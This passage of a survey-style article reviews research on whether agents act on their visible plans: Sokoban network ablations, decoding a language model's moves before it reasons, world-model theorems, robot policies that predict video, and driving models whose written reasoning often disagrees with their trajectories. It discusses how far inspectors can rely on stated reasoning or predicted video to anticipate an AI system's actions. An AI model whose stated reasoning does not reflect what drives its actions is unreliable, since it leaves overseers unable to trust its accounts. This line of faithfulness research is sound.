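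An easier test is to reset the agent's hidden state to the blank one it has at the start of a level. A half-finished Sokoban board is a valid puzzle, so the agent can in principle plan again from there. If it now follows the altered display when it didn't before, its memory probably kept it on the old route. If it merely plays badly, the reset may have removed something else it needed. Letting it wait for a few steps, as Bush and colleagues did, would show whether it only lacked time to form a new plan.

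Taufeeque and colleagues partially reset the DRC by clearing what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and letting the network recompute them from the observation, so that those channels could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, they also cleared a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The DRC therefore relies heavily on its stored routes. But it has no displayed plan that could conflict with them, so the experiment can't show which of the two would determine the moves of an agent like Thinker.

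### Reading a language model's plan before it reasons

Language models that write out their reasoning also have a visible plan and a hidden state. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through grid mazes one step at a time. They trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations, taken either just before it began to reason or just before it answered.

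Their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For longer sequences, it did better before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Accuracy in decoding the maze itself also fell, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the general layout and towards the next step.

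Some information about the move therefore exists before the model writes any reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model has already decided. The activations also contain the goal's approximate position, and in an open grid, someone who knew only that the goal was up and to the left could guess the next move about half the time. A larger decoder did no better, which is evidence against the decoder solving the maze by itself, but even a small decoder could guess from the goal's direction. The big improvement after reasoning also suggests that the text contributes to the choice, or at least makes it easier to decode.

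Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the action by replacing activations with those from an altered maze. The action changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the words describing the maze or immediately before the action. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where the decoder had read the plan had no effect. Whether the model acts on the plan the decoder reads therefore remains open.

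### What a capable agent's policy must contain

The DRC learned part of a world model although nobody asked it to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some agents can't avoid doing so. Their theorem concerns agents that accept many different goals, each made up of subgoals to achieve in order. The number of subgoals is the depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can query the agent can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

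|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The experimenter asks the robot to push it 100 times and make it open either at most k times or more than k times, and the robot's first action indicates which goal it is aiming for. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 69 or less, and "at most k" when k is 70 or more. The experimenter can work out the probability, 70 in 100, from the point where the agent switches, without looking inside the robot.

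For a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the formula puts the estimate for this door within about 0.065 of the truth. The formula is much less informative about rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the error could be as large as about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. A very capable agent may therefore contain little information about rare accidents, which are often what a safety inspector cares about most.

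The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. The environment must have a finite number of states, with every state reachable from every other, and its rules can't change over time. The agent's goals must also look more than one step ahead, because Richens and colleagues proved that it may be impossible to learn anything about the probabilities from an agent with only one-step goals, even a perfect one. The DRC has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, and the evidence for its partial world model comes from its weights and activations.

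In a small test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to environments the agent only partly sees, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no realistic agent will be competent at every goal in a large world, and proves that competence at a small set of goals guarantees knowledge of only some transitions.

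None of these results shows that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows the policy contains a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses it for anything in particular. A lookup table that listed a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem, and an experimenter could extract a world model from it, but an agent using the table would never predict anything before acting. An agent with a labelled world model could also satisfy the theorem through its policy network alone, even if the labelled model had no influence on the agent's actions.

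## Robot policies that predict video: whether the actions use the predicted future

Some recent robot policies, known as world action models, generate a short video of the future along with the robot's movements. Designers can build the network so that the movements don't depend on this predicted future. In that case, the video may not be a reliable way to check for mistakes, such as the gripper closing on the wrong cup, before the robot moves. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, that a plausible prediction doesn't show that the model captures the effects of the robot's actions or helps the robot decide what to do.

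### How video and actions share a network

Many world action models start from a video-generating network already trained on web footage. Their designers add a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs a chunk of movements covering the next second or two. Robot demonstrations are scarce and web video is plentiful, so they hope that what the video network has learned about how objects move will help the robot in new situations.

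Both networks work by denoising. They start from random numbers and remove some of the noise in each of several passes, until a clean video or series of movements is left.

The networks handle their data as tokens, each a list of numbers that represents part of the current image, part of the future video or a movement. Tokens exchange information through attention, and an attention mask specifies which tokens can receive information from which others. However good the predicted video is, it can affect the movements only if the mask lets the action tokens receive information from the future-video tokens. The action tokens can always receive information from the current image, so there is always a direct path from the image to the movements.

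The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes other ways to connect video and actions. Some models generate the video first and infer the movements from it, while others generate both together. Some give the action part only the video network's internal features, and some predict video only as a training exercise.

### Fast-WAM acts without predicting

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, asked whether a robot needs to predict the future while it acts or only while it learns. Fast-WAM learns to predict video, but its mask never lets the action tokens read the future. When it acts, it drops the future tokens, runs the video network once on the current image and passes the resulting activations to the action expert. Yuan and colleagues compared it with three variants on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of about 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO,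 a set of 40 simulated tasks:

| Version | Future that the actions can read | RoboTwin success (%) | LIBERO success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint | Video denoised together with the actions | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first | Video generated before the actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM without video training | None | 83.8 | 93.5 |

In tests of Fast-WAM, predicting the future while acting made almost no difference to task success, but leaving out video training lowered the RoboTwin score by 8 points. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM, which acts without generating video first, took 190 milliseconds to produce a chunk of movements, compared with 810 for the version that generates the video.

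Like Dreamer, Fast-WAM benefits from its world model during training but doesn't need to predict anything when it acts. Even if the trained network generated a video, the mask would prevent that video from influencing the movements.

The comparison shows that a separately trained agent can do without the prediction, but not that an agent with a prediction ignores it. Fast-WAM never had a predicted future to use, so it had to learn to act from the current image and the instruction alone. The joint version did have one and may have learned to rely on it. Testing this would require interfering with the joint version's future tokens after training.

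The scores for individual tasks suggest that the predicted future affects the movements. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 51% for the joint version and 53.5% for the video-first version. But the joint and video-first versions were better at moving a stapler onto a pad, scoring 83% and 87% against Fast-WAM's 70.5%. If those two versions had ignored the predicted future, they would probably have scored closer to Fast-WAM on each task, though chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gaps.

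### The difference on unfamiliar tasks

Six months later, *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two designs on tasks and scenes unlike those in training. Both had the same video network, training data and amount of training, and differed only in the attention mask, which let the action tokens read the future in one version but not in the other.

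| Test on LIBERO tasks | Actions read the future (% success) | Actions can't read it (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Altered cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| Held-out tasks, no data | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| Held-out tasks, video without actions | 69.90 | 5.90 |

On familiar tasks, the two versions scored within a point of each other, as Yuan and colleagues had found. Everywhere else, the version without the predicted future did worse, so a test on familiar tasks alone would not have shown the difference. The same thing happened on a real two-armed robot, where both versions scored about 87% on the tasks they had learned. When Zhou and colleagues changed the lighting, the layout or the background, the version that read the predicted future scored 68.3% and the other scored 25.2%.

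For the held-out tests, Zhou and colleagues trained on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and tested on the fourth. For the last row of the table, they also trained the models on videos of the held-out tasks. These videos didn't include the robot's motor commands, so only the video network could learn from them. Adding the videos raised the success rate by 63.65 points when the model could use the predicted future to choose actions, and by 3.80 points when it couldn't.

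A likely explanation is that an action expert with access to the predicted future mainly has to learn how to get from the present scene to the predicted one. It can reuse this skill in a new task once the video network can predict how the task should look. Without the predicted future, the action expert has to infer what the task requires from the current image and the instruction, and it was not trained on the right movements for that task.

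This is also better evidence of dependence than an ordinary comparison between two trained agents. The videos could have improved either the network's representation of the current image or its predictions. Both versions could benefit from a better representation, but only one could use the predictions, and nearly all the gain was in that version. The predicted future must therefore have influenced that version's movements, at least on the held-out tasks.

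A model can also contain information about the future that its actions don't use. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) examines world action models that don't generate a future when they act. Training on video had put much predictive information into the deeper layers, but mostly in directions at right angles to those that the action expert, the part that produces actions, reads. For example, suppose a layer's activations are two numbers, one for where the cup is now and one for where it will be. If the action expert multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, even a perfect prediction would have no influence on the action. A probe trained on the same layer would still find the prediction easily, just as probes found channels in the Sokoban network that correlated with its plan but didn't control its moves.

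### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then examined how much of the predicted future the action expert needs. They took a model trained to read the predicted future, which normally denoises its video in ten passes, and stopped the video network early without retraining. The action expert denoised the movements as usual, using the activations from the last video pass completed.

With a single pass, the future tokens are pure noise when the network processes them. Even so, on the group of LIBERO tasks used for this test, the model beat the version that couldn't read those tokens by 26.4 points in altered scenes, 8.2 with few demonstrations, 13.4 on held-out tasks without video and 89.8 on held-out tasks with video. Running up to nine more passes never added more than 1.8 points, and in altered scenes every longer run scored at least 1.6 points lower than the single pass.

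Random noise contains no information about the robot's future, so the benefit must come from the activations that the network computes while trying to remove it. In training, the network sees a real future y mixed with noise ε,

(1 − t)·y + t·ε

and learns to predict ε − y. When t = 1, the input is only ε, which says nothing about y. The network can still use the current image and the instruction, so its best prediction is ε minus the average of all the futures that could follow. Subtracting that prediction from the noise gives

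ε − (ε − average future) = average future

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *iWAM* and point out that the estimate is the same for every sample of noise. If a gripper ends up at position 10 in half the demonstrations and 20 in the other half, the first pass ideally predicts 15. As an image, this would look like a blur of both outcomes. The network therefore has to make a rough forecast on its first pass even though its input is noise, and the action expert can read the activations that go into this forecast.

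The action expert had also learned to use noisy futures, because its training paired movements with futures at every noise level. When Zhou and colleagues trained models whose action expert read zeros or learned placeholder values instead of the noisy tokens, success on held-out tasks with video fell from 97.2% to about 10%. So extra tokens and computation aren't enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest that noise works because the video network learned to process it before being trained on robot data.

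They used these findings to build Simple-WAM, which runs its video network once over noise and never generates a frame. In half of its training examples, the future video is replaced with pure noise. Simple-WAM scored 79.5% in altered scenes, compared with 67.7% for the version that generates the whole video, and took 75 milliseconds per chunk instead of 287. They explain the higher score by arguing that an unfamiliar scene can corrupt a generated video but not noise.

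The joint design removes noise from the video and the movements together, and both finish at the same time. At every step, the actions are computed from a predicted future that still contains noise. This is a problem for anyone inspecting the predicted frames, because the action expert never received them in their finished form. The single-pass experiment suggests that most of what matters for success is available before any of those frames takes shape.

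The finished video may also be more specific than the forecast used to choose the movements. With different starting noise, the video might show the gripper approaching a cup from the other side, while the network's first-pass estimate would stay about the same. Seeing the gripper approach from the left in the video therefore isn't enough to conclude that the action expert used a forecast that specified the left. However, the experiment measured success rates, so the later passes may have changed individual movements without changing whether the robot succeeded.

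The noise doesn't mean that the robot ignores its world model, though, because its success depends on the activations at the future tokens.

### Which parts of the future affect the movements

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, first compared separately trained models and found the same pattern as Zhou and colleagues. Giving the actions access to the generated future raised scores by about 15 points on unfamiliar tests and lowered them by 2 to 4 points on familiar ones. They note that such comparisons can't establish whether the future influences a trained model's actions, so they also changed the generated future inside trained models and measured how much the movements changed.

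The two models tested each predict two future segments. Mixing these segments with up to 50% noise changed the movements by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. Swapping the order of the segments changed the movements by about 2.4% on familiar tasks and reduced success by 6 to 11 points. On unfamiliar tasks, it changed the movements by 13% to 14% and reduced success by 24 to 32 points.

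Tang and colleagues conclude that the order of events in the predicted future matters more than its exact content. An error in an object's appearance may therefore have little effect on what the robot does. But a mixture with 50% noise still contains much of the original content, so the experiment doesn't show that the content is irrelevant. The swap also creates a future unlike those in training, so some of the drop in success could come from the action expert performing worse on unfamiliar input in general.

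Which predicted frames are most informative may also depend on the stage of the task. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, ran 500 trials on a real robot with tasks such as opening drawers and handing over plates. A version that couldn't read the predicted future tended to fail more often while searching for an object or approaching it. The researchers also disturbed the near, middle and distant parts of the predicted future separately. Before contact, the robot was more sensitive to changes in the middle and distant parts, while grasping and placing depended more on the near part. Someone who checks only the last predicted frame could therefore miss the part that matters most for a grasp.

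### GlanceWAM: one imagined frame that the actions read

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the action expert a finished prediction instead of a partly denoised one. The model predicts a single frame about three seconds ahead and keeps it for roughly four chunks of movements, each lasting 0.8 seconds. The action expert also receives, as an input, how far in the future the frame still is. The frame stays in the video network's compressed form and is converted to a picture only if a person wants to see it.

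Predicting three seconds ahead gave a success rate of 71.6% on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 66.3% for predicting 1.4 seconds ahead. The scene barely changes during one chunk, so a prediction is almost a copy of the present. An accurate video of the next 0.8 seconds is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how a scene will change.

Wang and colleagues trained one model with the imagined frame and one without it. The model trained with it succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, compared with 64.4% for the other. When they replaced the frame with zeros in the model trained with it, its success rate fell to 61.6%, below that of the model trained without it, so the model had learned to rely on the frame. The drop is probably not just a reaction to an unfamiliar input, because the frame had sometimes been left out during training. Keeping the correct frame but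 giving the action expert the wrong time for it reduced the success rate almost as much, to 61.8%.

In a more detailed test, Wang and colleagues overwrote small patches of the imagined frame with the matching patches of the current image and measured how much the robot's movements changed. The movements changed most when the overwritten patches showed the important interaction, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door. Attention, which shows where the action expert reads, peaked in similar places, but the correlation was moderate (0.55) and the test covered only 12 situations.

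The predicted frame doesn't have to be sharp. Success was 71.2% when the model generated the frame in one pass and 71.5% when it used ten passes, although the images visibly differed. Kapoor and colleagues' result implies that a one-pass frame should be close to the average of the possible futures. The action expert seems to need the rough layout of the scene, which an average preserves when the possible futures are similar.

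GlanceWAM is comparatively well suited to inspection, because a person can convert the imagined frame to a picture before the robot acts on it, and changing the frame changes the movements. But the frame shows only roughly where things should be in three seconds. It doesn't show the gripper's path, which the action expert works out with help from the current image. It also lacks fine detail. On a real robot, GlanceWAM was worse than a leading policy that predicts no video at picking up a cube three centimetres wide, which takes up only one or two tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the precise alignment in that task to current visual feedback.

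### iWAM: a specific future without a picture

Kapoor and colleagues' iWAM keeps the single pass over noise but changes what it represents. They had found that the ordinary single pass isn't always enough. They trained models on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations from 564 scenes, and tested them in new environments. In simulation, a model that generated the future video first succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, while Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2%. A model whose action expert learned from a single pass over noise succeeded in less than 3%, although the same method had matched the video-first model on an altered version of LIBERO.

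The difference probably comes from how varied the futures are. Futures generated from random noise differed from the demonstrated ones more than ten times as much on DROID as on LIBERO. An average over futures is a useful guide when they are similar, but it gives little indication of which to pursue when they are very different.

Training on random noise also creates a mismatch between the predicted future and the demonstrated movements. In one demonstration, the gripper closes on a pair of tongs at the hinge, but a video generated from random noise shows it closing too early, around the arms. If training pairs that video with the demonstrated movements, the action expert has to learn movements that don't lead to the future it is given. Kapoor and colleagues found that generating the complete video from random noise during training hardly improved the fit, so the problem isn't only that the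 network stops after one pass.

To solve both problems, iWAM's video network learns to convert noise into a finished future video, or a future video back into noise, in one step. During training, the network takes the future video from each demonstration and computes the noise that would produce it. It then runs once from that noise towards the future, and the action expert learns from the activations in this pass. When the robot acts, the model draws random noise and runs the same kind of pass. Since the network has learned to connect each sample of noise with a particular future, the activations can represent one of the possible futures instead of their average.

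The full iWAM model succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated attempts. On a real robot, a faster version succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 80% for the video-first model and 13.3% for Fast-WAM. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describes another model that passes hidden states for future positions to its action part without finishing the video.

These results limit what we can conclude from Zhou and colleagues' single-pass experiment, whose tasks probably had less varied futures than DROID. The training also differed. Zhou and colleagues' action expert learned from real futures at many noise levels, while Kapoor and colleagues' unsuccessful version learned only from pure noise. It is therefore unclear whether Simple-WAM would also fail on DROID.

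An inspector could obtain a picture of the future that iWAM predicts, although the robot doesn't need one. If v is the output of the single pass, the predicted future is approximately ε − v, which a decoder could turn into frames. These frames would be more closely related to the movements than a video generated from new noise, because the frames and movements would come from the same pass. But editing the frames would not change the movements, because the action expert reads activations from the middle of the network, before the output exists. GlanceWAM's action expert, by contrast, reads the imagined frame itself.

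### Checking the video against the movements

An inspector can also check whether the video and the movements agree. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a method that uses a separate network to infer the robot's motion from the imagined video, then compares it with the model's proposed movements. Such agreement is useful for choosing between candidates, and in *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) it was strongly associated with success.

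A match between the predicted video and the robot's movements doesn't show that the video controls the movements, just as with the driving model AutoVLA's written decisions, but the video can still be a good forecast. *GreenWAM* (2026) includes a failed attempt to put blocks in order in which the model correctly predicted that they would end up in the wrong order. Someone watching that video could have stopped the robot in time, whether or not the robot used it to choose its movements. In another failure, in a scene with randomised conditions, the predicted video didn't match what happened.

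Agreement between the predicted video and the robot's movements can also be misleading when little happens. *Is the Future Compatible?* identifies failed attempts with little motion in which the two seem to match well. If the robot barely moves and the video shows a scene that barely changes, they agree almost automatically, so an inspector also needs to check whether the video shows any progress towards the goal.

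## Driving models that write out their reasoning before steering

Many driving models describe their next manoeuvre in words before they output a trajectory. This description is the part labelled as the planner. The model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026), for example, receives an image from the front camera, the car's path over the past 1.5 seconds, its speed and acceleration, and the intended direction of travel. It names the objects that might affect the car, writes an explanation of about 100 words, and picks a category for speed and direction. It then predicts the car's positions over the next four seconds.

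### What the trajectory can read

These models generate text one token at a time, and each new token can draw on everything before it through attention. To avoid repeating work, the network stores what each layer has computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. This cache holds features of the camera images, the past path and the instructions as well as the reasoning. When the model generates the trajectory, it can still draw on all of these, not just the reasoning.

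AutoVLA generates its trajectory in the same sequence as its text, using tokens that stand for physical movements. Alpamayo uses a separate action expert to generate its trajectory, as many world action models do. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert reads the whole cache of the matching layer in the language model. The expert denoises values for acceleration and curvature, which the model converts into positions using the car's current speed. If the expert outputs only zeros, the car therefore continues straight ahead at that speed.

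### DriveMind: equal scores without reasoning or images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested how much a driving model's trajectory depends on images, written reasoning and written data about the car. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from recorded human drives, which keeps these three inputs separate so that researchers can remove any of them. The car data consist of its speed, its path over the past three seconds and a navigation target. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning used for training. Its prompt included the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver went on to take, and instructed it to write as if it were predicting.

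Data about a car's motion can alone predict a lot about where it will go. In one DriveMind scene, a car moves forward at 3.71 metres per second through a gentle left-hand curve. If it kept that forward speed and its sideways speed kept changing at the average rate of the past three seconds, after three more seconds it would be about 1.4 metres from where the human driver was. The scoring rules count a three-second prediction as a miss only if it strays more than 6 metres from the human's path, so this simple extrapolation would pass.

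Song and colleagues trained a separate agent for each combination of inputs, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They tested the agents on 14 types of scenario, with up to 200 scenarios of each type. The open-loop score compares the predicted trajectory with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, a simulator moves the car along its predicted path and assesses collisions, progress, speeding and comfort, while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The table gives the results for predictions three seconds ahead.

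| Inputs and reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, car data, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, car data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Car data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning, speed, navigation | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images, reasoning, navigation | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Images, reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

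An agent with no images and no reasoning drove as well as the full agent, even in the hardest scenarios, such as turns and lane changes. In those, it scored 88.84 in closed loop, compared with 88.56 for the full agent. Agents based on another vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, gave similar results. The full agent had slightly fewer collisions, but the difference was about ten crashes in at most 2,800 scenarios and could be chance.

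The low scores without car data are weaker evidence than they look. Song and colleagues interpret them as a sign of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by using a convenient pattern instead of the understanding the task is meant to require. But any planner would do worse without knowing the car's speed, which the images in DriveMind don't reveal because each shows a single moment. At 10 metres per second a car covers 30 metres in three seconds, and at 15 it covers 45.

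The blind agent's score is better evidence of a shortcut, because a car can't respond to a red light it has no information about. But it also shows that the test is too easy. If a blind agent can get 92.54, reasoning can improve the score only slightly, so we can't use the test to find out whether reasoning would help in situations that demand it. Song and colleagues themselves argue that we can't use such scores to tell understanding from extrapolation.

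These comparisons are also retraining controls. Manalu and colleagues object that the comparisons don't show whether one fixed model's trajectory depends on its reasoning. Song and colleagues report one replacement test that avoids this problem. They took the agent trained with reasoning and replaced the driving decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene. The agent then generated its trajectory as usual. Its closed-loop score was 92.17, compared with 92.38 with the original text. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene gave a score of 92.27.

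If the agent had regularly followed the wrong decisions, its score should have dropped much further. But the rest of the reasoning still described the right scene, so the agent could have gotten part of the correct decision from it. The scores are also too coarse to reflect small changes in the trajectory.

Song and colleagues also measured the network's attention while it generates the trajectory. In the final layer, 27% goes to the car data, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. These measurements are too weak to support their conclusion that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected, because the reasoning gets more attention than the car data in the early and middle layers. A network may also attend to an input but make little use of it.

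### The false-speed probe

To test a trained agent's reliance on car data without retraining it, Song and colleagues falsify its velocity. They add a small sideways component, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v, and leave the images unchanged. If p is the predicted end point before the change and p̃ the end point after it, they report two averages over all the scenes:

Mean final deviation = average of |p − p̃|

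Relative intervention degree = average of |p − p̃| / (δ·v·T)

where T is the length of the prediction in seconds. The denominator is how far the false velocity would carry the car sideways if nothing corrected it. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second with δ = 0.1, the false sideways speed is 1 metre per second, which adds up to 3 metres in three seconds. A ratio of 1 means that the predicted end point moved by exactly this much.

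| δ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean final deviation (metres) | 0.55 | 2.17 | 3.75 | 5.89 | 15.46 |
| Relative intervention degree | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.04 | 2.17 | 2.04 |

Song and colleagues argue that a planner grounded in the scene should barely react to a false velocity reading, because the images show the car's true position and heading. One objection is that a sound planner should also respond to velocity, since a car drifting sideways needs a different trajectory from one that isn't. A still image can't prove that the velocity reading is false, and although the recorded past path contradicts it, trusting the latest measurement is reasonable.

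This objection explains some reaction, but not one this large. A planner that treated the reading as correct should steer back towards its lane, so its end point should move by less than the uncorrected drift, giving a ratio below 1. The agent's ratio rose above 2, so it amplified the drift. Slow cars could inflate the average ratio because their denominators are small, but this doesn't affect the deviation in metres. That deviation grew almost elevenfold when the false velocity grew fivefold, from δ = 0.02 to 0.10. GPT-4o, without any driving-specific training, had a ratio of 1.35 at δ = 0.10.

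The probe reveals less about the reasoning. If the trajectory changes while the text stays the same, the car data affected the trajectory directly, but a large direct effect doesn't rule out an indirect one through the text. A model that used its reasoning to choose between left and right and the car's speed to set exact distances would still react strongly to a false velocity.

To address this, a second version of the probe mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a car that had been merging from the left appeared to have come from the right. Song and colleagues did not change the car's current state. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every output they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

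### What reinforcement learning did and did not repair

Song and colleagues next tried to connect reasoning and trajectory with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the agent produced eight answers and received rewards for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct output format. Training reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. This raised the closed-loop score of the model without driving training from 36.99 to 84.51. An agent trained the same way without car data reached only 55.44. The score of the agent that had already learned from DriveMind fell from 92.38 to 91.74.

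They also tried a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that matter in a scene. Through reinforcement learning, the agents came to mention more than 70% of them. But in the agent that had first learned from DriveMind, the false-speed probe with δ = 0.10 still moved the trajectory's end point by 5.77 metres, almost as much as with the earlier rewards.

None of these rewards depended on whether the trajectory followed the text. An agent could earn the maximum reward by writing an accurate description and then extrapolating its trajectory from its speed. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that rewarding good text and good driving separately isn't enough to repair the connection between them, but not that reinforcement learning can't repair it.

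*Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make reasoning and action consistent. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 model didn't receive this training, but the later Alpamayo-1.5 did. Replacing the stated decision with one from another scene moved Alpamayo-R1's trajectory 7 centimetres more than rewording the decision did. For Alpamayo-1.5, the difference was 48 centimetres. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that new text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo-1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

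The text was still an unreliable description of the driving even when it had more influence. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory ended on the stated side in 59 of 121 scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's did no better. Training for faithfulness can help somewhat. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a driving model trained this way scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one trained with leading alignment methods, and 18% higher than one trained only to reduce trajectory errors.

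### KITScenes: ten models in unusual situations

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual driving scenarios in Germany for *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, because ordinary driving gives a model little to reason about. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, includes accidents, road closures, construction zones, snow and fast overtaking. They tested ten models on it: four built for driving, three built for robotics and similar physical tasks, and three general-purpose models.

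For each scenario, they compared four stated actions with the predicted trajectory: steering and speed in the first three seconds, and steering and speed in the last two. A small language model sorted the wording into categories such as "decelerate slightly", and fixed rules sorted the trajectory into the same categories. Below 60 kilometres per hour, for example, a sideways shift of less than half a metre counted as steering straight.

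Depending on the model, the trajectory carried out all four stated actions in 3% to 50% of scenarios. Requiring all four to match is a strict test. On average, 61% of Alpamayo-1.5's stated actions matched its trajectory. If each action matched independently at that rate, all four would match in 14% of scenarios, close to the 16% that Wagner and colleagues found. Alpamayo's text may also have been harder to match because the model writes a single sentence in its own style, whereas the general-purpose models were told to state each of the four actions in fixed wording.

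Cosmos-Reason2, the model with the best match, may have benefited from another scoring rule. It often copied the car's past path instead of predicting a new one, and Wagner and colleagues replaced those copies with a path that continues straight at constant speed. That substitute path would automatically match any text that said to keep going.

### Executing the stated actions through a vehicle model

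When the words and the trajectory disagree, either could be the better choice. To find out which, Wagner and colleagues extracted the stated actions and ran them through a kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. Each stated action sets a steering angle or an acceleration, and the equations turn these into a path. The researchers tuned the steering and acceleration values on human driving, separately for speeds above and below 60 kilometres per hour.

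They scored each path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with several reference manoeuvres. A comfortable path close to the expert's gets 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the driving instruction gets 4, and a crash gets 0. The last column of the table shows how often the stated actions scored higher than the model's own trajectory, excluding ties.

| Model | All stated actions executed | Score, own trajectory | Score, stated actions | Stated actions better |
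|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
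| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

Executing the stated actions improved eight of the ten models, though the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash were no larger than the variation between runs. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models have a good planner "trapped behind a bad decoder", meaning that they write down a sensible decision but fail to turn it into a matching trajectory.

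Part of the gain may come from the vehicle model rather than from better decisions. The six models not built for driving had to write out 25 pairs of coordinates, which is an awkward way to draw a smooth curve, whereas the vehicle model always produces a path that a car could drive. To test this, one could sort each model's own trajectory into the same action categories and run those through the vehicle model. If the scores rose just as much, the improvement would come from the vehicle model and not from the reasoning.

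The method also makes the car easier to inspect, because the images can affect the steering only through the stated actions. A person who reads those actions knows roughly what the car will do. However, the actions leave out detail. Even when Wagner and colleagues supplied the correct actions, taken from the human expert's trajectory, the vehicle model scored only 5.93 out of 10.

The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. They had the best trajectories of all ten models, and executing their stated actions instead lowered their scores by 0.39 and 0.37. Their action expert can read image features directly from the cache, and these carry more detail than the few categories of steering and speed in the stated actions. Wagner and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the usual problem, in that a good decoder bypasses a worse planner. This case is more worrying for an inspector, because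 the bypass makes the car drive better and its designers have little reason to remove it.

### Removing and corrupting the reasoning

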